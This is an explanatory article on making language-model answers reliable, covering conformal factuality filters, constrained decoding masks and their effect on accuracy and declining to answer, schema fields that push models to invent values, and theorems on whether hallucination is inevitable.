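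The key assumption is exchangeability, meaning that the new question could swap places with any calibration question without changing the joint probability distribution of the questions. The probability is an average over questions and possible calibration samples. The guarantee could therefore hold for a system with a 10% error rate overall even if it were wrong 2% of the time about famous people and 40% of the time about obscure ones.

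### How much content survives

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 questions from each of three collections. About a quarter of the short biographies GPT-4 wrote were free of false claims. Deleting roughly half of the claims raised the share to about 80%. In a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, the system removed his date and place of birth and a statement that he had been nominated three times for an award, but kept the outline of his career. For questions that people had typed into Google, deleting a quarter of the claims raised the share of fully correct answers by about 15 percentage points.

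Stricter targets remove many more claims. Rehman and Yeh (2026) applied the method to systems that search for documents in several steps in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They used two small models and three sets of 60 questions. At a target of 95%, between 96% and 97% of responses met the standard, but only 4% to 31% of the claims remained. A response with no claims left counts as fully supported because it contains nothing false. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini on two of the question sets.

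| Question set | Target | Responses with any claims left | Claims kept | Fully supported, among responses with claims left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 80% | 65% | 45% | 70% |
| Natural Questions | 90% | 32% | 20% | 74% |
| Natural Questions | 95% | 10% | 4% | 72% |
| TriviaQA | 80% | 93% | 81% | 81% |
| TriviaQA | 90% | 78% | 60% | 90% |
| TriviaQA | 95% | 48% | 31% | 95% |

The guarantee held on both TriviaQA and Natural Questions. A stricter target made the remaining answers more reliable on TriviaQA but hardly did so on Natural Questions, where the system reached 95% almost entirely by returning nothing.

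A likely reason is the scoring formula, which multiplies two similarities for each retrieved document d and takes the largest result:

R(c) = max_d [ sim(question, d) × sim(c, d) ]

This score measures whether claim c is about the same subject as a relevant document, not whether the document supports it. Better scores need not take much computation. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* that small models trained to recognise entailment did as well as large language models or better, using less than a hundredth of the computation. Even so, all the scoring methods they compared kept few true claims when the target was high.

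Rehman and Yeh also had each language model label its own claims as supported or not. The guarantee in their test therefore applies to the model's labels, and it extends to factual accuracy only if those labels are correct.

Deleting claims one at a time is a problem when they depend on each other. For example, the system may remove the second step of a calculation but keep the third, which relies on the second. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) changes the filter so that the claims it keeps are coherent as a set as well as true.

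### When new questions differ

Chen and colleagues tested the filter when its calibration set no longer matched the questions or answers. They calibrated it on claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to another model's claims. The share of fully correct answers fell below the target, most of all in mathematics. An operator who upgrades the chatbot but keeps the old threshold creates the same mismatch.

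In another test, some true claims were replaced with plausible false ones. Correctness dropped sharply as the share of false claims grew. Adding enough of these false claims to the calibration set restored the guarantee but left many more answers empty. An operator can't know in advance how many to add.

*Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) applies related statistics to retrieved evidence and reaches similar conclusions. A shift in the questions calls for recalibration, and the guarantee assumes that the search found the right evidence. A stricter threshold can't make up for an unreliable scoring method.

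### What an operator can promise

With a solver, an operator can guarantee that a particular answer's conclusion follows if the formal rules match the policy and the translation matches the answer. An airline could use that guarantee to defend a particular refund decision. Amazon's service returns the rules behind each valid verdict, so a lawyer can check them for mistakes. However, the proof doesn't show how often the two conditions hold. The 99.4% figure was measured on one benchmark and depends on how many wrong answers the chatbot produces. In that test, the checks approved 1.8% of the wrong answers. If 5% of an airline's draft answers were wrong and the same rate applied, the checks would approve a wrong answer for about one request in 1,100.

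Conformal factuality lets an operator promise that, on questions like those in the calibration set, at least 95% of responses will contain no claim that the annotators would have rejected. A company that produces 100,000 summaries a month could plan for up to 5,000 that contain such a claim, but it could not tell a customer whether a particular summary was one of them. To describe the service honestly, it would also have to publish how many responses came back empty.

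A wrong formal rule, like a wrong entry in the clinic's table, affects every customer it applies to until someone corrects it. A calibration that no longer fits produces scattered errors with no common cause to look for, so the operator will discover them only by having people check a fresh sample of answers, and must then calibrate again.

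## How restrictions change accuracy and the willingness to decline

A mask changes how the model writes an answer, whereas a checker that runs after generation can only accept or reject it. Masking can lower accuracy even when the right answer is available, and it can lead a model to answer when it should decline.

### How a mask distorts the choice of answer

Suppose a patient asks the clinic's chatbot which doctor is in on Tuesday. The model has a 90% chance of beginning with "Dr Lee" and a 10% chance of beginning with "Dr Silva". After "Dr Lee is in on", it gives 99% to Tuesday, which the table does not support, and 1% to days when Dr Lee does work. After "Dr Silva is in on", it gives 90% to Tuesday, which the table supports, and 10% to Wednesday, which it does not.

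At the first step the mask blocks neither name, because a permitted sentence can begin with either, so the software picks Dr Lee 90% of the time. The mask blocks "Tuesday" only when the model reaches the day, and by then the chatbot can no longer switch doctors. It says something like "Dr Lee is in on Thursday", which is supported but doesn't answer the question.

| Answer | Model alone | Mask at each step | Unsupported sentences discarded |
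|---|---|---|---|
| Dr Lee, Tuesday (unsupported) | 89.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Dr Lee, a day he works | 0.9% | 90% | 9.1% |
| Dr Silva, Tuesday | 9% | 10% | 90.9% |
| Dr Silva, Wednesday (unsupported) | 1% | 0% | 0% |

The last column shows the results when the model writes freely and software discards every sentence that the table does not support. Statisticians call this conditioning. It preserves the model's original odds among the permitted sentences, which were ten to one in favour of Dr Silva. Step-by-step masking changes the odds to nine to one in favour of Dr Lee.

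Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, express the difference through the feasible mass, the divisor in each masking step. If p(z) is the model's own probability for a permitted answer z, and α_t is the feasible mass at step t, the masked probability is

q(z) = p(z) / (α_1 · α_2 · … · α_T)

In sentences about Dr Lee, the permitted continuations at the last step have a total probability of 0.01, so masking makes the permitted sentences 100 times as likely. For Dr Silva's Tuesday, that total is 0.9, so masking raises the probability by only a ninth. Conditioning divides the probabilities of all permitted answers by the same number, here 0.099, so the ratios between them stay the same.

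Reddy and colleagues measure the distortion at each step as log(1/α_t) and call the total a "projection tax". With base-2 logarithms, the clinic's mask produces about 6.0 bits of distortion on average. Conditioning produces 3.3 bits, the least possible for any method limited to the permitted sentences. Masking changes the probabilities as little as the rule allows at each step, but more than necessary over all the steps together.

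However, discarding bad answers is slow. The chatbot would need about ten attempts for each usable sentence, and might need thousands for a long output. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) lists methods that approximate conditioning with less computation. One of them, sequential Monte Carlo, writes many partial answers in parallel. When the mask removes most of the probability from a partial answer, the software usually drops it and continues with copies of the others. In the clinic example, most of the answers that begin with Dr Lee would disappear at the word "Tuesday".

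A prefix tree has the same weakness as the clinic's mask, because the first tokens of a name commit the model to one branch. This may be why Qwen3-8B lost accuracy on CLINC150 when Xu and Bouyarmane added their tree. Correcting the distortion would only restore the model's own probabilities, though, and those can also favor the wrong name.

### Drafting first and constraining afterwards

Reddy and colleagues trace much of the distortion to brackets, quotation marks and field names. In one example, a model has to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and reply in JSON with a single field for the answer. Without the mask, it would begin with a word such as "Ok", so the opening bracket that the mask requires is very unlikely. Under the mask, it answered 27, the value of 2x − 1, instead of 14, the value of x.

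Their remedy is to have the model write a draft without a mask, then read the question and the draft together and write the JSON under the mask. With the solution already in the draft, the model in the example gave nearly all its probability to 14. A draft also makes the required punctuation more probable. For the smallest model, the feasible mass on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 0.46 to 0.82.

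The tests used six open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on four sets of problems. An answer counted only if it was both correct and in valid form. Drafting first raised the average score from 32.9% to 43.5%. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the smallest model's score rose from 15.2% to 39.0% and the largest model's from 86.4% to 95.2%. The table gives results for MATH500, the competition problems, and the accuracy of the drafts.

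| Model | Draft alone, any format | Mask only | Draft, then mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 24.6% | 6.0% | 19.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 15.0% | 38.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.4% | 43.6% | 52.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.0% | 47.6% | 58.6% |

The final answers were worse than the drafts. In the four models for which Reddy and colleagues checked this, the second step turned between 16% and 27% of correct drafts into wrong answers and corrected at most 3.3% of the wrong ones. If the draft contains an invented fact, the second step will probably keep it and put it into valid JSON.

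Drafting first helps partly because it lets the model write more tokens. When both methods had the same total number of tokens, its lead on MATH500 shrank from 23 points to 3 for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, but only from 14 points to 9 for the smallest model. The extra step adds little time, about 13% for the 7-billion-parameter model.

### Whether the mask or the format does the harm

The dispute over these losses began with *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), in which Tam and colleagues reported that models reason worse when they must answer in formats such as JSON, and that stricter formats do more harm. The company dottxt, which develops Outlines, replied that the comparison was unfair. Later studies have tried to establish whether the harm comes from the mask or from asking for the format.

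Lee and colleagues tested six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Asking for a format in the prompt lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and adding a mask lowered it by another 1.6. The models were most likely to switch from a right answer to a wrong one when the format made their output much shorter or much longer than usual. Having them answer in prose and convert the result afterwards recovered most of the lost accuracy.

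Reddy and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion on MATH500. Describing the format in the prompt lowered their models' scores by at most 5.2 points, while adding the mask lowered them by a further 9 to 28.

The scoring may explain much of this disagreement. In that comparison, Reddy and colleagues gave the unmasked models credit for correct answers in the wrong format. Their main results for the same problems also require a valid format. On this stricter score, the 14-billion-parameter model got 47.0% with a prompt alone and 47.6% with the mask. Across the six models, the mask changed the score by between −0.4 and +3.4 points. Most of the correct answers that the mask seemed to eliminate were in a format that a program expecting JSON could not have read.

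In *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026), the measured loss of accuracy also depends on how answers are scored. Ray tested three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters on 1,000 short problems each, including arithmetic, logic and tracking who holds an object. A mask that allowed only an answer field raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100% but lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. When an answer also had to be in valid form to count as correct, accuracy fell only from 12.0% to 11.0%.

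The mask's effect varied widely between tasks. In arithmetic, the unmasked models found the right answer 32.2% of the time but put it in usable form only 3.3% of the time, so the masked models' 5.3% was an improvement in practice. In object tracking, nearly all unmasked outputs were already valid, and the mask lowered accuracy from 29.0% to 16.5%. One of the three models, SmolLM2, became more accurate with the mask.

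As with the bank's message categories, the mask also made errors harder to detect. Outputs that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%.

Ray tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a calendar task that involved turning 200 meeting requests into JSON. Every output was valid with or without the mask, but the mask lowered the share with the right details from 91.5% to 48.0%. In 102 of the 104 failures with the mask, the only error was the length of the meeting, as when the model wrote 180 for a 30-minute request.

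### What the proof of harmlessness covers

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, side with those who blame the format, and they offer a proof. Let Y* be the correct answer and Z_t the feasible mass at step t of writing it. If the mask allows Y*, then

P_mask(Y*) = P(Y*) / (Z_1 · Z_2 · … · Z_T) ≥ P(Y*)

Each Z_t is at most one, so dividing by them cannot make the correct answer less likely. This applies Reddy and colleagues' formula to a single answer.

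The theorem is correct, but its guarantee is weak. At the clinic, the mask raises the probability of the right answer, "Dr Silva is in on Tuesday", from 9% to 10%, as the theorem requires. It also raises the probability of a supported but unhelpful answer about Dr Lee from 0.9% to 90%.

The proof compares a masked and an unmasked answer that follow the same prompt and the same reasoning. If the model has to reason inside a JSON field, the mask also applies to the reasoning and can change it. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' own experiments, Qwen3-1.7B had to join the last letters of four names. It scored 9.8% when it reasoned inside masked JSON, but 65.2% when it reasoned in prose and the mask applied only to the final answer.

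The proof also concerns the average over random draws, whereas most of the experiments used the most probable token at each step. The conclusion still holds in that case because, if the unmasked answer is right and the mask allows every token in it, those tokens remain the most probable and the answer stays the same.

A more serious limitation is the assumption that only one string is correct. When several wordings count as right and the mask allows only some of them, the total probability of a right answer can fall. Nguyen and colleagues asked models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative" but used a mask that allowed only other words, such as "Favorable" and "Disappointing". The best model's accuracy fell from 94.6% to 85.8%. With a mask that allowed the original two labels, it scored 94.8%.

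In the main experiments, masked models generally did better than unmasked ones given the same prompt and expected format. The largest gains again depend on strict scoring. When Gemma 2 9B had to answer GSM8K questions in JSON, masking raised its score from 0% to 86.7%, because almost none of its unmasked outputs met the exact format. The scoring rejected even correct JSON if it was wrapped in code-block markers, which many programs would strip off.

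Other gains came from restrictions that gave the model information about the answer, such as its length. For the four names, a mask that required exactly four letters raised one Llama model's accuracy from 53.6% to 71.0%. In one case the model had correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a but then wrote "oya", and the mask made it write the missing letter.

Ray's main experiment does not meet the conditions of the proof, because the masked models could write only an answer, while the unmasked ones could work out the problem first. The calendar task comes closer to meeting them, because it involves copying details rather than reasoning and the schema allows the correct output, so at first it looks like a counterexample.

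But every unmasked output in that task already followed the schema. A mask that allowed all of those outputs would have had almost nothing to block, so if nothing else had changed, the results should have been nearly identical. Some other difference must explain the drop. The prompts may have differed, since Ray's published template doesn't list field names such as "duration_minutes", and the unmasked model could hardly have guessed them all correctly 200 times. The mask may also have been narrower than the schema, because many masking programs fix the order of the fields, although JSON does not. Ray doesn't report the sampling settings, which could have differed too. Anyone using the same set-up would still get the wrong meetings, but the experiment doesn't establish that blocking invalid tokens caused them.

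### Larger and newer models

Most of these experiments use open models that are small by current standards. Tests on commercial models suggest that the loss of accuracy from a simple format has largely disappeared. Lee and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast scored on average 1.6 and 4.3 points higher, respectively, on reasoning tasks with a JSON mask than in free prose.

One exception was OpenAI's small model GPT-5.4 nano. It performed well with a JSON mask, but a mask for XML, another data format, lowered its score on mathematics problems from 88.9% to about 30%. It filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of calculating. The previous version scored 86.7% under the same XML mask. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained the newer model mainly on JSON.

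More demanding formats can still lower accuracy. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) asked models to divide their solutions to hard mathematics problems into many JSON fields, mostly by prompting and without a mask. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with or without the format, but Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5%, largely because it ran out of tokens before finishing. Lee and colleagues saw no such loss in the same model, probably because they required only one field for the reasoning and one for the answer.

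Fan also tested Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger model, on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Its accuracy fell from 96.2% to 91.0%, a difference of seven problems out of 133. This is weak evidence, but it is consistent with Fan's view that a format lowers accuracy when the task is near the limit of what a model can do.

Accuracy also depends on how the service requests the format. GPT-4o mini solved 60% of the hard problems in free prose and 51% in OpenAI's basic JSON mode. When Fan forced it to reply with a function call, it solved only 10%, because it wrote the function's inputs without writing out any reasoning first. When Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini reasoned freely before formatting, they recovered 80% to 87% of the accuracy they had lost with the detailed JSON format.

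### Declining when "None" is allowed

*The Format Tax* explicitly excludes function calls, where a mask determines which answers a model can give, not just how it writes them. Janghoon Lee (2026) examined this case in *Repair, Not Improvement*. The task was to pick the right tool for a user's request from ten candidates, or to answer "None" if none was suitable.

Lee took 200 requests from the MetaTool benchmark and used each twice, once with a suitable tool on the list and once without. Lee gave them to three Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, in English and Korean, making six settings. In the first of three conditions, the model could write up to 256 tokens freely. In the second, the software stopped it at the end of the first line. In the third, a mask also limited its output to the ten tool names and "None". All three conditions used the same prompt, with an instruction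 to answer "None" when no tool applied.

A mask limits both the length and the wording of an answer, and the middle condition separates these two effects. The table gives changes in percentage points. The first three columns of figures cover requests with no suitable tool, and the last covers requests that had one.

| Setting | Declining: effect of stopping early | Declining: effect of the mask | Declining: both together | Choosing the right tool: both together |
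|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, English | −6.0 | −23.5 | −29.5 | +17.0 |
| 0.6B, Korean | −20.0 | +19.5 | −0.5 | +20.0 |
| 1.7B, English | −2.5 | −24.0 | −26.5 | +11.2 |
| 1.7B, Korean | −11.5 | −13.0 | −24.5 | +10.1 |
| 4B, English | 0.0 | −8.8 | −8.8 | +59.6 |
| 4B, Korean | −0.5 | +2.0 | +1.5 | +62.7 |

The masked models declined correctly less often than models writing freely in four of the six settings. In the other two, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. In Korean, the smallest model lost 20 points when it stopped early and regained almost all of them with the mask, so a study that compared only free writing with masking would have found almost no effect.

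The losses are consistent with Nguyen and colleagues' theorem, even though the prompt was the same and the mask allowed the correct answer, because the theorem assumes a single correct string and this test accepts more than one. Lee's scoring accepts any free answer that mentions "None" before any tool, so "The answer is None" counts as correct. The mask blocks that sentence at its first word, and some of its probability goes to tool names.

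The models chose the right tool more often in every setting. The very large gains for the 4-billion-parameter model are probably due in part to the scoring, which rejects any answer that names more than one candidate and so penalises a model that discusses its options. Whether the mask helps overall depends on how often users make requests that no tool can handle. For the smallest model in English, it reduces total errors only if such requests make up less than about 37% of traffic. An operator who considers a wrong call worse than a missed one should set that limit lower.

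The paper's title refers to the cases where the mask turned a wrong answer into a correct "None". Lee found 698 of them when comparing the mask with stopping early, and in 545 the unmasked output contained no readable answer. Lee concludes that the mask repairs unreadable outputs but does not improve the model's judgment. The numbers support this for about four fifths of the cases, but in the rest the mask seems to have changed a readable wrong answer into a right one.

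Lee predicted that the mask would do more harm in Korean, but the results did not support this. In an unplanned further analysis, the share of probability that the mask removed at the first token predicted the harm only when that share exceeded about 48%. This suggests that a feasible mass below roughly one half is a useful warning sign, at least for small models choosing from a short list.

### Fields that require a value

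A mask can also leave out the option to decline. In a study that Lee describes, Fangzheng Li and colleagues found that a JSON schema stopped open models from calling any tools, because the mask never allowed the character that starts a call. A required field similarly keeps a model from answering "I don't know".

In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) tested models with questions whose answers were not in the input. For example, one question was how people felt about a social media post, but the input included only the post and its number of reactions, with no text from replies. Usman compared free prose, a JSON schema with a value for insufficient evidence, and a schema with required fields and no such value. One model recognised in prose that there was nothing to report, but invented a sentiment in all 40 trials when the schema required one.

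*Padding to k* (2026) reports Usman's finding that required fields led ten of 13 models to invent an answer every time. Open models also ignored the value for insufficient evidence when the schema offered it, even under a mask. A prompt instruction not to invent answers had no effect on four of the six models that Usman tested with required fields. A developer who has solved the problem in a chat window may therefore reintroduce it by switching to JSON.

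The study also tested a commercial model, Claude Sonnet, which invented a crowd's reaction in 90% of trials but never invented an individual customer's. Training can evidently teach a model to leave some fields unanswered, but the model may still invent answers for fields that look less sensitive.

*Padding to k* reports a related problem with lists. When a schema sets a minimum number of items, open models pad the list to reach it. For example, if a contract mentions two deadlines and the schema requires at least three, the model may invent a third.

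Some instructions require false values. *SO-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for extracting information from images, tells models what to do when the image doesn't contain the answer for a required field. For text, the default is a row of hash signs, which a reader can recognise as a placeholder. For a field with a fixed list of options, the model should choose the first option if the schema sets no default. If the options were "approved" and "rejected", in that order, the model would record every illegible decision as an approval.

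A developer can let a field accept "null" for gaps such as the missing due date in the meeting notes, but Usman's results suggest that this option is not enough. The developer also needs to test the system on documents where it should leave the field empty.

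## What mathematical results say about a guarantee

Tests can measure how often a system declines when it should, but they can't prove that it always will. Several theorems address whether this can be guaranteed, including some from papers whose titles seem to rule it out. The theorems depend on assumptions about what a system knows, what counts as an error and whether it may abstain, and a bounded system violates most of them.

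### Facts that appear only once in training

Yuan's argument about softmax implies that any model that gives every sentence some probability will occasionally produce a false one. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) worked out how often this has to happen for arbitrary facts, which nobody could infer from other facts, such as what a certain person ate for lunch last Tuesday. Their setting favours the model because the training text contains no errors, each document states at most one such fact, the world does not change, and there is no misleading prompt.

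The theorem concerns calibrated models. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. Similarly, a language model is calibrated if the facts it generates with a given probability occur, on average, with about that probability in real text. Pretraining, the first stage of training, produces a "base model" and pushes it towards calibration by rewarding accurate prediction of text.

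The proof uses a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953 for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose the training text contains 10,000 statements about people's lunches, and 2,000 of them report a lunch that no other statement mentions. A statement picked at random then has a 20% chance of reporting a lunch that appears nowhere in the other 9,999. A new statement from the same source is in almost the same position, so it has about a 20% chance of reporting a lunch that is not in the training text.

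A calibrated model must therefore give about 20% of its probability to unseen lunches. It can't tell which of them really happened, and the false combinations of person, food, place and day vastly outnumber the true ones. Nearly all of the 20% therefore goes to falsehoods. In its simplest form, the theorem states that with a probability of at least 99% over possible training sets,

hallucination rate ≥ m − c − 300 · F/H − 7/√n

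In this formula, m is the share of statements whose fact appears only once, c measures how far the model is from calibration, F and H are the numbers of true facts and possible false ones, and n is the number of statements. The proof assumes that all unseen possibilities are, on average, equally likely to be true. In the example, the last term is 7 percentage points, so a perfectly calibrated model would invent at least 13% of its lunches. With a million statements and the same share of single mentions, the minimum would be 19.3%. Kalai and Vempala also construct an almost calibrated model whose rate is no higher than m, so the minimum can't be much higher in general.

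The theorem does not apply to arithmetic, which follows rules. It also gives little reason to expect invented references, because most publications appear in several places. Kalai and Vempala suspect that invented references have other causes, such as a model's limited capacity. They consider it justified to look facts up in a database, even one built only from the training text. This supports using a library catalogue as a bound. They also see no clear statistical reason why a model must misreport a document it has been given, since software can compare the output with the document and discard mistakes.

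These results do not show that hallucination is inevitable. Later stages of training reduce it but worsen calibration. A mask or a checker also worsens calibration, because it gives zero probability to every claim outside its list, including true ones.

### Why judging and writing are linked

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the theory to prompts, to models that can say "I don't know", and to errors of every kind. They compare writing with the task of judging whether a given statement is valid. In their test for judging, half of the statements are valid ones from the training distribution and half are errors chosen at random. Any language model can take this test. It accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The result is

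error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is a calibration gap: the difference between how often the model writes statements that it would accept and how often they occur in real text.

In the proof, a model can fail the judging test by accepting errors or by rejecting valid statements. Each error that it accepts has a probability above 1/|E|, so if it accepts a tenth of all possible errors, it must write those errors at least a tenth of the time. If a calibrated model instead rejects statements that make up a tenth of real text, it must assign a tenth of its own probability to statements that it would reject. Valid statements can account for only a little of this, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest goes to errors.

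Birthdays are a good example because there is no pattern to learn. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. The 2024 inequality gives no useful minimum for birthdays because there are only 364 wrong dates for each right one, which makes the term 300 · F/H equal to 0.82. The new theorem for arbitrary facts replaces that term with 2/364, or about half a percentage point. If a hundred million training examples gave birthdays, and 20% of them concerned people whose birthday appeared only once, a calibrated base model would get at least about 18% wrong.

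Base models are only the starting point for commercial products, and later training could teach them to decline. Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage this, because they reward a guess over a blank, as multiple-choice exams do. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. They propose that each question should state a confidence target t and that a wrong answer should cost t/(1 − t) points. A model whose answer has a probability p of being right then has an expected score of

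p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above zero exactly when p, the probability that the answer is correct, is greater than the target t. A target of 50% gives a penalty of one point for a wrong answer, which is the rule AA-Omniscience uses, and a target of 90% gives a penalty of nine points. Ordinary scoring also rewards guessing by systems with search when the search finds nothing useful.

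### A fixed table that can say "I don't know"

The best theoretical case for a bound is a brief counterexample in the same paper. Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that every system must hallucinate by describing a program with a calculator and a fixed database of questions and answers. The program answers questions in the database, such as "What is the chemical symbol for gold?", works out sums like 3+8, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. If the database is correct, the program never states a falsehood.

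The program is consistent with the inequality because it is badly calibrated. If the error rate in writing is zero, the inequality requires δ to be at least twice the error rate in judging, minus |V|/|E|. The program abstains far more often than real text does and gives no probability to most true sentences. It therefore fails as a model of language, but that does not matter for a clinic's timetable.

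A program that answers only from its database would still look bad on most tests. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the database covers 600 of them. The program scores 600. If a second system uses the same database but guesses the other 400 answers and gets a tenth of them right, it scores 640 and makes 360 false statements. A buyer who looked only at accuracy would choose the second system.

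The program in the counterexample answers only a fixed set of questions, so it doesn't have to match free wording to a table entry. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not cover ambiguous questions, as when a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. The program must also keep its option to abstain, and masks often weakened that option in the tests described in the previous section.

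### The diagonal argument

Kalai and colleagues cite *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), by Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli, as an example of the view they reject. Xu and his co-authors represent the truth as a function that gives the correct answer to every question. A model hallucinates if its output differs from the function's. They prove that for every model a computer can run, there is some computable function on which it hallucinates.

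The proof uses a diagonal argument, a technique Georg Cantor introduced in 1891 to show that some infinite sets are too large to list. Suppose a program can list models M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, all of which always produce an answer, and suppose the possible questions are numbered too. Let the correct answer to question 1 be one that M₁ does not give, the correct answer to question 2 be one that neither M₁ nor M₂ gives, and so on. Each model is then wrong on every question from its own number onwards. A computer can calculate the correct answers by running the models, so the function that assigns correct answers to questions is computable, but no model on the list matches it.

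This proof uses an artificial truth, defined to differ from whatever the models say. The theorem therefore shows that no model would be right in every conceivable world, but not that a particular model is wrong about ours or that people will ever ask the questions it gets wrong. The proof also counts "I don't know" as a hallucination unless that is the correct answer under this definition, which is why Kalai and colleagues can reach the opposite conclusion without finding a mistake in the proof.

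Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) object in *On the Limits of Language Generation* that the definition is much stronger than the one they use, and that this makes impossibility far easier to prove. They compare it to asking a model for the next digit in a sequence of zeros and ones when either digit may follow. No finite beginning determines the next digit, so nobody could be sure of getting it right.

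The argument does not apply to a finite domain because the construction needs infinitely many questions. The clinic has 20 doctor-day pairs, each a yes-or-no question, so there are 1,048,576 possible timetables. If the construction uses one question against each program, it stops after 20 questions and produces a timetable that the first 20 programs on the list get wrong. A later program that stores this timetable gets every answer right. The mathematics guarantees that a correct program exists for every possible timetable, but someone still has to find out which timetable is the real one.

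### Avoiding errors and covering everything

Kalavasis and colleagues studied a conflict that does not depend on an artificial truth. They used a framework called generation in the limit, which Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan introduced in 2024. In this framework, a "language" is the set of all valid statements, and everything outside it is a hallucination. The generator starts with a possibly infinite list of candidate languages, in which the real one is not marked. It receives valid statements one at a time, and every valid statement eventually appears. It succeeds if, from some point on, it produces only valid statements that it has not yet received.

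Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that this is possible whenever the candidates can be numbered. However, their algorithm covers less and less of the language in order to keep its output valid. They left open whether a generator could also achieve breadth, meaning it could eventually produce every valid statement it has not seen.

Suppose the valid statements are whole numbers. The real language contains either all whole numbers or all those from some lower limit upwards, and the lowest example so far is −7. A generator that produces only numbers higher than all its examples is always valid, but it leaves out all lower numbers. A generator that allows every number from the lowest example upwards is also always valid, and it covers the whole language if the limit is −7. But if there is no limit, it misses infinitely many numbers, however many examples it gets. A generator that allows all whole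 numbers has breadth, but it hallucinates if there is a limit, and valid examples alone can never show that −8 is invalid.

Kalavasis and colleagues prove that this conflict arises for every collection of languages that a learner can't identify from valid examples. Most interesting collections are of this kind. If a generator had both validity and breadth, a learner could identify the real language by testing which statements the generator can produce and comparing them with the candidates. But E. Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had proved decades earlier that no learner can identify the real language in such collections. The proof requires that one can decide whether a generator can produce a given string, which is possible for any system that writes token by token. Moses Charikar and Chirag Pabbaraju, and Kalavasis and colleagues in a later paper, have since proved similar limits without that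 condition.

The conflict between avoiding all errors and covering every valid statement remains even if the generator may miss any finite number of valid statements, as long as its range of outputs eventually stops changing. But if the generator may miss more, it can avoid errors and still cover a lot. In 2025 Kleinberg and Fan Wei described an algorithm that eventually makes no errors and covers a substantial part of the language. All these results concern what happens after unlimited examples, so they do not predict the error rate of a real model.

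Negative examples remove the conflict between validity and breadth. In the example with whole numbers, one reliable report that −8 is invalid shows that there is a limit and that it is −7. With valid and invalid examples, a generator can achieve both validity and breadth for any list of candidates that can be numbered. Kalavasis and colleagues regard this as a theoretical reason to train models on human feedback, which identifies wrong outputs.

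A finite list of candidates also removes the conflict, and the clinic has only about a million possible timetables. In practice, the clinic can give the chatbot its timetable directly, so the chatbot does not need to learn it from examples. The chatbot can then state everything in the timetable, which gives it breadth relative to the timetable.

The need for negative examples also affects automatic detection. Karpowicz cites a 2025 result by Amin Karbasi and colleagues that a detector can't learn to recognise hallucinations if it is trained only on correct statements, but can if experts also supply labelled errors. A detector trained only on valid numbers would have no basis for flagging −8. The result doesn't rule out using signals inside a model to predict errors on average. It also applies only to detectors that have to learn what is valid, so a program that already has the clinic's table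 needs no examples of errors.

### An auction between parts of a model

In 2025, Karpowicz began the first version of his paper by promising to explain why it is "impossible to create large language models that do not hallucinate". He treats a model as an auction in which its parts compete to influence the answer. These parts might be attention heads, which combine information from different places in a text. Each part has private knowledge and receives a credit or a charge for its contribution.

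Karpowicz asks for four properties. The parts must be truthful, meaning that none gains by misreporting its knowledge. Information must be conserved, meaning that all credits and charges add up to zero. Every part with relevant knowledge must have an incentive to contribute. Finally, the answer must be the best that the reported knowledge allows.

According to a theorem that economists proved in the 1970s, only one family of payment rules combines truthful reports with the best outcome. Under these rules, the accounts balance only if the total credit can be divided into amounts that each ignore one part's own report. For two parts, this means one amount that depends only on the first part's report plus another that depends only on the second's. Suppose each part knows one relevant fact, and the value of an answer is the number of distinct facts in it:

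| Parts that report | Value if they know different facts | Value if they know the same fact |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only the first | 1 | 1 |
| Only the second | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1 |

When the reports contain different facts, the division is easy because each report adds one. When they contain the same fact, the first three rows still require each report to add one, which would make the last row 2. The last row is 1, so no division works. Karpowicz calls such knowledge "contested". With more than two parts, the problem arises in this simple model only if all of them share a relevant fact.

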